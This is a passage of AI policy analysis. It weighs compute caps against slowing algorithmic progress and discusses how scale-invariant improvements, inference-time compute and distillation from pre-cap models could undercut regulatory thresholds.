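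The opposite policy, slowing algorithmic progress while letting compute grow, looks harder. Another proposal, *AI 2040*, would do this while training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Over that range, a gain that grows as C^0.2 would rise from 3 to nearly 50, making it much harder for researchers to miss. Forethought also expects the extra compute to open new pools of ideas.

A cap would do less to stop scale-invariant improvements. Josephson warns that these could produce significant gains below any regulatory threshold, and that methods that use more computation when a model answers make thresholds harder to set. Developers could also use large models trained before the cap to train smaller ones, as DeepSeek did with R1. If a government later lifted the cap, developers might already know several methods that help only in larger runs and could use them all at once.
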